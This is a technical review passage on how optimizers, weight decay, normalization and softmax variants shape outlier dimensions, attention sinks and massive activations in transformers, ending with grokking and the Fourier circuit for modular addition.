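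The activation function in the feed-forward layers also affects the size of outliers. Most current models use SwiGLU, which multiplies each hidden unit's value by a gate that can grow without limit. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced this gate with one between 0 and 1 in a 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 800, and the loss hardly changed, going from 1.957 to 1.955.

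### Outliers and similarity between tokens

He and colleagues partly explain why normalization and the scale of a layer's output affect outliers, using an identity that links kurtosis to how similar different tokens' vectors are.

Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Two matrices summarize it:

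G = XXᵀ, where Gₐᵦ is the dot product of tokens a and b
F = XᵀX, where Fᵢⱼ measures how coordinates i and j vary together

The diagonal entry Fⱼⱼ is n times the average squared value of coordinate j, so the kurtosis K, in the version that He and colleagues use, is the average of (Fⱼⱼ/n)² over the d coordinates. The entries of F and of G have the same sum of squares, because the trace of XᵀXXᵀX equals the trace of XXᵀXXᵀ. Splitting the sum for F into its diagonal and the rest gives the identity:

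n²d·K + (sum of Fᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j) = sum of all Gₐᵦ²

It is easier to interpret when all the token vectors have the same length, as they do right after a normalization layer without trainable scales. Each Gₐᵦ is then d times the cosine similarity of the two tokens. Dividing by n²d and dropping the off-diagonal term, which is never negative, leaves a bound:

K ≤ d × (average squared cosine similarity)

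For example, with 768 coordinates and an average squared similarity of 0.01, the kurtosis cannot exceed 7.7. A kurtosis of 61 requires an average squared similarity of at least 0.08. Large outlier dimensions can therefore occur only if the tokens' vectors resemble each other.

The reverse doesn't hold, because tokens can be similar without producing outliers. Suppose all tokens have exactly the same vector. If every coordinate of that vector is 1 or −1, the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If only one coordinate is nonzero, the kurtosis is 768. Rotating the stream doesn't change any cosine similarity, so it only moves weight between the two terms on the left of the identity. Similar tokens can therefore show up as outliers or as many moderately correlated coordinates, and the optimizer influences which of these happens. This fits He and colleagues' observation that the link between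 similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer is diagonal.

In He and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW model, the layer with the worst outliers also had the most similar tokens. Its kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 and its average similarity at over 0.8, at about the same point in training. They took this as evidence that similarity encourages outliers. But a coordinate that is huge on every token also makes all tokens similar, so the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. They have better evidence from an intervention, in which scaling down the layers' outputs made tokens less similar and shrank the outliers.

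### OrthoAdam and its dependence on the architecture

Kaul and colleagues designed an optimizer specifically to test whether Adam's choice of coordinates causes the outliers. OrthoAdam draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each of the model's weight matrices at the start of training and never changes it. With g as the gradient, written as one long vector, each step goes as follows:

ḡ = Qg
s̄ = the step Adam would take for ḡ
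θ ← θ − ηQᵀs̄

OrthoAdam keeps both of Adam's running averages in the rotated coordinates. It differs from SOAP mainly in that its rotation is random rather than computed from the gradients, so any reduction in outliers can't come from finding especially good coordinates.

The main comparison used a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on web text. Adam gave a kurtosis of 140. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum, gave 70.5, SGD with momentum gave 5.0, and OrthoAdam gave 3.0, the value expected for random directions. OrthoAdam's perplexity was 26.8 and Adam's was 26.6. SGD with momentum needed eight times as many steps but reached a lower perplexity, 25.3, so a worse model doesn't explain its low kurtosis. Caples and Neuhaus found the same difference between Adam and SGD earlier, in a model about a tenth of this size.

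However, all of these runs also used two changes to the architecture. The normalization layers had one shared scale instead of a scale for each coordinate, and attention used softmax-1, a variant of the usual softmax that allows a head to pay little attention to every token. When Kaul and colleagues undid either change, OrthoAdam stopped working:

| Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
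|---|---|---|---|
| One shared scale | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm, one scale per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| One shared scale | Ordinary | Not reported | 323.0 |

In the third row, OrthoAdam's outliers are worse than Adam's. This is probably because a separate scale for each coordinate lets the architecture single out coordinates, and an optimizer that treats all coordinates alike cannot undo that. Sharing one scale across coordinates helped only moderately under Adam, lowering the kurtosis from 230.4 to 140.0, but it accounted for nearly all of the reduction under OrthoAdam. This would explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar change in a model trained with Adam.

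The symmetry argument predicts no outliers under SGD only if the architecture has no preferred coordinates. The SGD runs used the shared scale, so it remains uncertain how SGD would behave at this size with ordinary LayerNorm.

The effect of the softmax seems to come partly from massive activations, which are extreme values on the first token and have more to do with attention than with persistent outlier dimensions. In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately. With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of the later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. Massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because in a Llama 2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone seems to have changed nothing, with a kurtosis of 169.5 on later tokens against 170.0 for Adam. Adding softmax-1 reduced it to 6.9.

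These results are hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. The softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream rotates. So with a shared scale and a truly random rotation of all the weights, training should favor no coordinate, whichever softmax the model uses. Something in these runs must still have depended on coordinates, possibly the rotation itself. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, so a full rotation matrix for them would have about 350 billion entries. Any practical version probably has to use more structured rotations that need less memory, and these may not hide the original coordinates completely.

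### Muon and the embeddings

Park and colleagues tested Muon at a more realistic scale, training 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens. For their baseline, they followed the usual practice of training the embeddings, the matrices that connect tokens and vectors, with Adam. They then tried two changes to the architecture. The first was normalization with a single shared scale, much like the version in the OrthoAdam experiments. The second was to add one trainable matrix after the input embedding and another before the unembedding, which can spread any outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates. After training, one can multiply these matrices into the embeddings, so the finished model has an ordinary architecture.

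| Optimizer | Change to the architecture | Excess kurtosis | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 1818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | None | 1575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | None | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Shared scale | 66.69 | 41.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Embedding projections | 703.23 | 40.0 |
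| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Both | 0.04 | 41.4 |

The usual Muon setup, which still trains the embeddings with Adam, barely reduced the outliers. Training the embeddings with Muon as well removed most of them, which suggests that the embeddings were a major source. If Adam makes a few coordinates of the embeddings large, the residual stream carries those large values into later layers, even if the optimizer used for those layers doesn't favor particular coordinates.

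Only all three changes together brought the excess kurtosis to about zero, with little effect on benchmark scores. The result held up when Park and colleagues trained a model this way on a trillion tokens. They conclude that outliers are a consequence of training strategies and not inherent to language models. "Training strategies" is a little loose, because two of the three changes are to the architecture. The table has no row for Adam with both architectural changes, so it doesn't show how much Muon contributes to the final figure. Muon is probably necessary, because a model trained with Adam and a shared scale still had a kurtosis of 140 in experiments by Kaul and colleagues.

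DeepSeek-V4's mix of Muon and AdamW is closest to the second row of the table, so a model trained this way may still have outlier dimensions.

It is also unclear whether switching optimizers after pretraining makes any difference. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, originally reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization than models fine-tuned with Adam. In a correction notice, they explained that the training software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the experiment had not compared Muon with Adam.

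### Do outlier dimensions have a function?

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions are an artifact of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature of the text. Their main reason is that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. The experiments in *S2D* lend this some indirect support, since shrinking the largest singular values preserved or improved accuracy, with a 1.2% improvement for the vision-language model LLaVA.

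But a number that is the same on every input can still be useful. For example, many layers in neural networks include a bias, a useful constant that they add regardless of the input. If an outlier dimension doesn't respond to the input, that is good evidence that it doesn't represent a topic or a grammatical role, but much weaker evidence that the model has no use for it.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found a use of this kind. They studied the last layer of eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates, out of several thousand.

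Setting these coordinates to zero made most of the models much worse at predicting the next word. Pythia-12B's accuracy dropped from 43.0% to 34.3%, and Qwen-14B's from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without its outliers, Pythia-12B also predicted more distinct tokens, 11,116 instead of 7,504. When the researchers instead kept only the 36 outlier coordinates and zeroed the rest, the model mostly predicted very common words such as "the" and "a", and was right 4.7% of the time.

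In the unembedding matrix, the rows for frequent words tend to have large entries in the outlier coordinates, with the same sign as the outlier values, so the outliers raise the scores of those words. This happens even when a frequent word would be wrong. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", as in "United States", the outlier coordinates still add about 5 to the score of "the". "States" gets the highest score only because the other 5,084 coordinates add more to its score. The outliers therefore bias the prediction toward common words, and the other coordinates override that bias when the context calls for it.

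This account fits five of the eight models. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost almost no accuracy without their outlier coordinates, and StableLM-12B lost a lot but had no clear preference for frequent words. Macocco and colleagues also note that earlier work on BERT, an older language model, found the opposite effect, where removing outliers made the model predict frequent words more often.

Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that the model doesn't need outlier dimensions to favor common words. At step 500 it had only one outlier dimension but already overpredicted words like "the" and "of". Most outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000 and took over this role later. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points when they appeared, but by 3.3 points by step 16,000.

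Qiu and colleagues propose a different function, which could also apply to earlier layers. They argue that models use persistent outlier dimensions, which they call "residual sinks", to control the size of the other coordinates. RMSNorm, the most common normalization layer in current models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight. If a vector has 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, the root mean square is about 3.3, so the division shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.3 and the outlier to about 30. Qiu and colleagues found that the trained weights for such outliers can be as small as 0.006, against an average near 1, which would reduce the outlier further to about 0.2. The model can therefore shrink or enlarge all the other coordinates by making the outlier larger or smaller.

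The small weights are good evidence that some models work this way, but the evidence that they need to is weaker. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately removed most of the outliers and raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, but that model also had to train with a much lower learning rate. He and colleagues removed normalization in a different way without hurting performance.

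Capping activations at 100 or less made training diverge, but the cap also cut off massive activations. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 10 in a model whose gated attention had already reduced massive activations, the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. When they instead gave the same model an explicit gate after each normalization layer, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951. If the outliers serve to rescale, the model can rescale just as well in other ways, such as with an explicit gate.

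The two sides of this dispute are more compatible than they look. A constant push toward frequent words and a constant that inflates the root mean square both need a large component in some fixed direction, but that direction doesn't have to be a coordinate axis. If the normalization layers use one scale for all coordinates, a component spread over all of them adds as much to a vector's length as one concentrated in a single coordinate, and the unembedding matrix can read it as easily. So the large component could be useful while its alignment with single coordinates is a side effect of Adam and of separate scales for each coordinate in the normalization layers. This would explain why rotated models without any outlier dimensions reach the same loss.

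In the main comparison from the OrthoAdam experiments, the largest activation was 432 with Adam and 43.5 with OrthoAdam. But a component of length 432 spread evenly over 768 coordinates would have a magnitude of only about 16 in each. The OrthoAdam model could therefore contain an equally strong constant component without any coordinate looking unusual. One could test this directly by averaging the vectors of many tokens in each model and comparing the lengths of the two averages.

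### How outliers distort similarity and neuron-level readings

Outlier dimensions make a model harder to study. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel argued in 2021 that these "rogue dimensions" obscure the quality of a model's representations. The problem is clearest with cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It divides the vectors' dot product by the product of their lengths.

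Take two unrelated tokens whose vectors have 999 ordinary coordinates with a typical size of 1. Their dot product is close to 0, and so is their cosine similarity. Now add one coordinate that equals 50 for both:

cosine ≈ (0 + 2,500) / (999 + 2,500) ≈ 0.71

Two related tokens with a similarity of 0.5 on the ordinary coordinates would get this instead:

cosine ≈ (500 + 2,500) / (999 + 2,500) ≈ 0.86

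The similarities were 0 and 0.5 and are now 0.71 and 0.86, so the gap between them is much smaller. Most of the similarity comes from one coordinate that carries no information about either word, and a researcher who misses this might wrongly conclude that the model represents all words as nearly the same.

Subtracting the average vector before computing similarities removes the part that all the vectors share. If the outlier coordinate also varies a lot, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps too. Checking the kurtosis is not enough, because rotation can change kurtosis but doesn't change cosine similarity. A model trained with SGD or OrthoAdam could have a kurtosis of 3 and still have misleading similarities if all its token vectors share a large component spread over many coordinates.

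Outliers can also skew methods that minimize squared error, including most sparse autoencoders. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 has as much variance as 100 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. An autoencoder can therefore look accurate overall because it reconstructs a few outlier coordinates well, even if it misses weaker features that matter more to the researcher.

Studies of individual coordinates have a similar problem. Suppose someone looks for the coordinates that represent French by listing those with the largest values on French text. The outlier dimensions will top the list, but they would also top it for English or computer code. Comparing each coordinate with its own average on other text avoids this mistake.

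Setting an outlier dimension to zero can mislead researchers about what it does. If the model becomes much worse at French, it has probably become much worse at everything else too, as the drop in Qwen-14B's accuracy suggests. In earlier layers, zeroing the dimension also changes how normalization scales the other coordinates. In the RMSNorm example above, it would make all the ordinary coordinates about 3.3 times larger at the input of the next layer, so the damage might have little to do with any information in the outlier dimension. Replacing the dimension's value with its average over many tokens is a better test because it removes only the variation and keeps the constant part.

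## Attention sinks and massive activations under different training settings

Massive activations are very large values in a few coordinates on only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a period or a line break. Outlier dimensions also have large values, but these are far smaller and occur on most tokens. The tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in the 350-million-parameter GPT-2.

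Massive activations and outlier dimensions respond to different changes in training. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam, the randomly rotated version of Adam, removed most of the outliers on later tokens but few of those on the first. Softmax-1 mainly reduced the outliers on the first token, lowering its kurtosis from 514.9 to 175.4 but leaving that of the later tokens at about 144.

### From massive activation to attention sink

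*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are pre-norm (Pre-LN) transformers, which normalize the input to each attention or feed-forward block but not the residual stream.

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it always gives itself an attention weight of 1. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to the first token of every text. In trained models, this map turns almost any first token toward one direction, s. Over 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Delimiters also end up near s because they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

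An early feed-forward block then amplifies s. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers. The block uses SwiGLU. If h is the normalized input, the output at coordinate k is

outputₖ = Σᵢ dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·h) · (uᵢ·h)

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are the two weight vectors of hidden unit i, and dₖᵢ is the weight with which that unit writes to coordinate k. For the tokens in question, the function SiLU hardly changes its input, so the output is quadratic in h. In a few coordinates a single direction dominates the sum:

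outputₖ ≈ λₖ(s·h)²

Doubling a token's component along s quadruples the output. The factor λₖ is very large in only a few coordinates, and these have almost the same s, so they spike together in nearly fixed ratios. Later layers add comparatively little to these coordinates, so the spike stays in the residual stream until a block near the end of the network adds values of the opposite sign.

Normalization makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which two are 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest have a typical size of 1. Its root mean square is about 35, so normalization turns the two large values into about 57 and 29 and shrinks the rest to about 0.03. Tokens with different content then reach the attention heads as almost the same vector. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that the normalized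 sink token in Llama 2 7B varies about ten thousand times less than ordinary tokens. Replacing it with a precomputed average preserved the model's performance, so the sink token carries hardly any information about the text.

A constant vector gives attention heads a default target. A head scores each earlier token by the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. Chen and colleagues found that queries have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the sink's key and about −0.2 with ordinary keys. The head's value matrix, which determines what a token contributes when it receives attention, maps the constant vector to almost zero, so a head that puts 95% of its attention on the sink adds little to the residual stream. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, which could disrupt the alignment, but the sink's score comes mostly from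 coordinates that rotate slowly.

A test with repeated tokens supports this account. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as a sink head if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average, in sequences of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B are sink heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The share drops to zero when the input is one token repeated. Gu and colleagues proved that in models like this one, every copy then has the same vector as the first token, so all the copies get massive activations and the attention spreads out over them.

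### Why heads need somewhere to put their attention

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies the consequences in a small artificial task. Each character is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the character before it, unless that character is one of three triggers ("t", "e" or a space). The character after a trigger copies the one before it. A one-layer transformer learned to use its attention head for the copying and its feed-forward layer for the other predictions. The head was active on the triggers, but on all other characters it put its attention on the first token and contributed almost nothing. The paper also reports a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

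They attribute sinks to a feedback loop. If a head has nothing useful to add, training moves its attention toward whichever token does the least harm. As that token receives more attention, any effect it still has on the output does more harm, so training shrinks that effect too, which makes the token an even better target. The first token is the natural candidate because it is the only one every other token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to each other freely, the fifth token became the sink instead.

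Guo and colleagues proved both halves of this loop in a simplified version of the model. If the first token's value vector is fixed at one that doesn't distort the predictions, the token's attention score grows like ½ log t, where t is training time. If the score is fixed instead, the value vector approaches one that doesn't distort the predictions. The proof uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps and without adaptive scaling or weight decay. This is good evidence that neither Adam nor weight decay is necessary for sinks, at least in a model this simple.

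### Weight decay

Training settings do affect how many heads become sink heads. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters (not counting the embeddings) and varied the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

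These models have only 80 heads, so the difference between no weight decay and the usual 0.1 is about two heads. Changing the batch size moved the share of heads with sinks by almost as much. The jump to 41.1% at a decay of 0.5 is much harder to dismiss, and it came with only a small rise in loss. Sinks disappeared at 2.0 and above, but this is weak evidence about them because decay that strong badly damaged the model.

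Sun and colleagues varied the training settings of a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. They measured sink heads in almost the same way, but allowed the sink to be any token in the first half of the sequence. The baseline used AdamW with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.1 and a β₂ of 0.95. Each of the other rows differs from the baseline in one setting.

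| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
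| β₂ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, while the share of sink heads fell. Normalization probably explains why activation size and the share of sink heads can move in opposite directions. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, tripling the two large values would still leave them at about 57 and 29 after normalization. Once a spike dominates its token, further growth hardly changes the heads' input, so the loss does little to limit that growth. Weight decay limits it by shrinking the weights that produce the spike.

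Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, argue that weight decay makes outliers worse because long training with decay makes a SwiGLU unit's two weight vectors, g and u, parallel, which turns the unit into a strong amplifier. This makes sense mathematically, since decay penalizes large weights, and the weights needed for a given amplification along s are smallest when g and u both point along s. Dong and colleagues saw the two vectors become steadily more aligned during training, although that could have other causes. Decay could also both align the vectors and limit how strongly the unit amplifies. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the limiting effect was clearly stronger.

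### Learning rate and β₂

Smaller learning rates produce fewer sink heads. In the 60-million-parameter models, the share of sink heads after 20,000 steps was 32.2% at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 18.2% at 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.9% at 10⁻⁴. Slower learning explains part of this difference, so Gu and colleagues also trained the models with smaller learning rates for longer. With a rate of 10⁻⁴ and four times as many steps, the loss was 3.67, better than the default model's 3.73, but only 6.3% of the heads were sink heads. The number of sink heads is therefore partly a training artifact, though the existence of sinks may not be.

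That result also counts against using sinks as a sign of healthy training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the share of sink heads is a robust proxy for how well optimization has gone, and many rows of their table fit this. But keeping the learning rate high until the end raised the share to 56.8% and worsened perplexity. In the smaller models, a weight decay of 0.5 more than doubled the share and also raised the loss.

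β₂ sets how long Adam remembers past squared gradients, which is roughly 10 steps at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. The long memory more than halved the share of sink heads and the size of the largest activation, but it also hurt perplexity. The comparison between 0.9 and 0.95 is cleaner because perplexity was the same. There the largest activation differed by about a quarter and the share of sink heads by only three percentage points.

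### Removing sinks or spikes through the architecture

Changes to the architecture have larger effects, often at no cost in performance. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator of the usual softmax. For a head whose score for token i is xᵢ, the attention weight is

exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

If a head gives two tokens a score of −5 each, ordinary softmax still assigns each half of the attention. Softmax-1 assigns each about 0.7%, so the head can stay idle without a sink. In experiments by Kaul and colleagues, the first token received the most attention in 53% of head-query combinations with ordinary softmax and in 2% with softmax-1. The massive activations also mostly disappeared. The average largest activation on the first token fell from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the 968 on later tokens.

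Gu and colleagues got a similar result by giving each head an extra trainable key whose value is always zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of the heads, and the massive activations disappeared. They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, so that the weights no longer had to add up to 1. In a one-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5% and removed the massive activations, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, sinks returned when they made the sigmoid weights add up to 1. The requirement that the weights add up to 1 therefore seems to be a major cause of sinks.

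Sun and colleagues tried other changes in their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
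| A gate on each head with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much any block can write to the residual stream, which prevents most of the spike in activations. The heads still form sinks on about the same scale, so massive activations are not the only way to make a sink. Gated attention removes both the sinks and the massive activations if the gate can respond to the current token. A fixed gate can't turn a head off for some tokens and on for others, and it leaves most of the sinks in place.

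The last row appears to show the opposite, with far fewer sinks and a spike ten times larger. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. However, they measured sinks on 64-token sequences, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. It may have more sinks at the positions it was trained on.

### Replacing Adam

Guo and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer on their copying task with SGD instead of Adam. The sinks remained but the massive activations disappeared. With Adam and a version of attention that doesn't force the attention weights to add up to 1, both disappeared. This agrees with the evidence from larger models that sinks and massive activations don't always occur together, and it shows that the choice of optimizer can affect whether they do.

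They measured the length of the first token's vector, which doesn't change when the residual stream rotates. The effect therefore can't depend only on which coordinates contain the large values, as it could with outlier dimensions. Adam's step size is a more likely cause. As a sink forms, the gradients that strengthen it shrink, which slows SGD down. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradients, so it can keep strengthening the sink at nearly the same pace. This would fit their observation that the first token's vector grows roughly linearly during training, both in the toy model and in the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo.

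OrthoAdam somewhat supports this explanation, since it rotates the coordinates but keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes. With the ordinary softmax, it lowered the average largest activation on the first token only from 7,018 to 4,285, and the sinks largely remained. The SGD runs by Kaul and colleagues would have been a better test, but they all used softmax-1, which removes sinks and most massive activations by itself. The evidence that SGD prevents massive activations therefore comes from a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 64 characters.

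In the Adam-trained toy model, deleting the first layer's output removed both the massive activation and the sink in the next layer, so the model was using the massive activation to produce the sink. The SGD-trained model produced sinks without a massive activation. A researcher who had studied only the Adam-trained model could therefore have wrongly concluded that sinks require massive activations.

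Park and colleagues found sinks without massive activations in a language model of realistic size, with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it with Muon and two architectural changes that suppress outliers. It had no activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, but many heads still concentrated their attention on the first token. Attention scores for ordinary tokens were mostly negative in the model trained with Adam, but more balanced around zero in the Muon model. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a sink at 0 with other tokens at −10 gets the same attention as a sink at 5 with other tokens at −5.

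Like the OrthoAdam results, this result doesn't rule out that the first token's vector is very long, with its length spread over many coordinates. Heads could then use it as a sink in the usual way. Such a vector is plausible because Muon's steps, like Adam's, don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. Park and colleagues have released the model, so comparing the lengths of its token vectors would show whether the first token's is unusually long.

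Attention sinks have so far appeared under every optimizer tested with the ordinary softmax: Adam, OrthoAdam, Muon and, in the toy task, SGD. They depend mostly on the architecture, though weight decay and the learning rate change how many heads have them. Massive activations are much more sensitive to training settings. Weight decay limits their size. Adam may be necessary for them to form, but it is not sufficient, because gated attention or extra normalization removes most of them even under AdamW.

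## How weight decay drives grokking in modular addition

Weight decay changes how many attention heads in language models have sinks and how large massive activations become. In small networks trained on arithmetic, it can determine whether the network ever generalizes or only memorizes its training examples. Researchers understand the circuits in these small networks unusually well, so they can study how weight decay affects a circuit as it forms.

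### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 50 + 60 equals 13. The network receives each number as a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. It has to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

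In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted the training entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They named this delayed generalization "grokking".

That run used Adam without weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, ten times the usual value for language models. They also compared training methods on a table of permutations of five objects. Weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed to generalize within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the alternatives, which included dropout, added noise and different learning rates. Even in the first experiments, then, weight decay was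 very helpful for grokking but not strictly necessary.

The time to generalize also depends on the amount of training data. When the training set covered 25% to 30% of the permutation table, reducing that coverage by one percentage point raised the median time by 40% to 50%.

### The Fourier circuit

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a transformer learns for addition modulo 113. Their setup has become a standard one. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, using a one-layer network with four attention heads, 512 neurons and no normalization. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay shrank the weights by 0.1% at each step. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. The network memorized its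 training pairs early and generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

The algorithm treats addition as rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a 113-hour clock, adding b means moving b places around it. Going past 112 leads back to 0, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires.

The embedding matrix first maps each input a to a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the point goes around the circle as a runs through all 113 values. The main network in the study used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

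The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs at each frequency, using the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These identities involve multiplying functions of a by functions of b. An attention head can compute such products because it multiplies what it reads from one token by an attention weight that also depends on the other token.

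Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the score is a weighted sum of the two values from the previous step. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies.

For a small example, take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. Their cosines are −0.901 and 0.623, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.782:

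cos(w(3 + 6)) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) ≈ −0.22
sin(w(3 + 6)) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) ≈ 0.97

This point is at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Frequency 2 doubles all the angles. The scores of the seven candidates are then:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
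| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding a second frequency increases the gap to 1.60, because the waves add up at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. This matters more with 113 candidates. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

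Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they removed the ten directions through which the neurons pass on the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). When they instead kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, the test loss fell by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the circuit accounts for essentially all of the network's performance.

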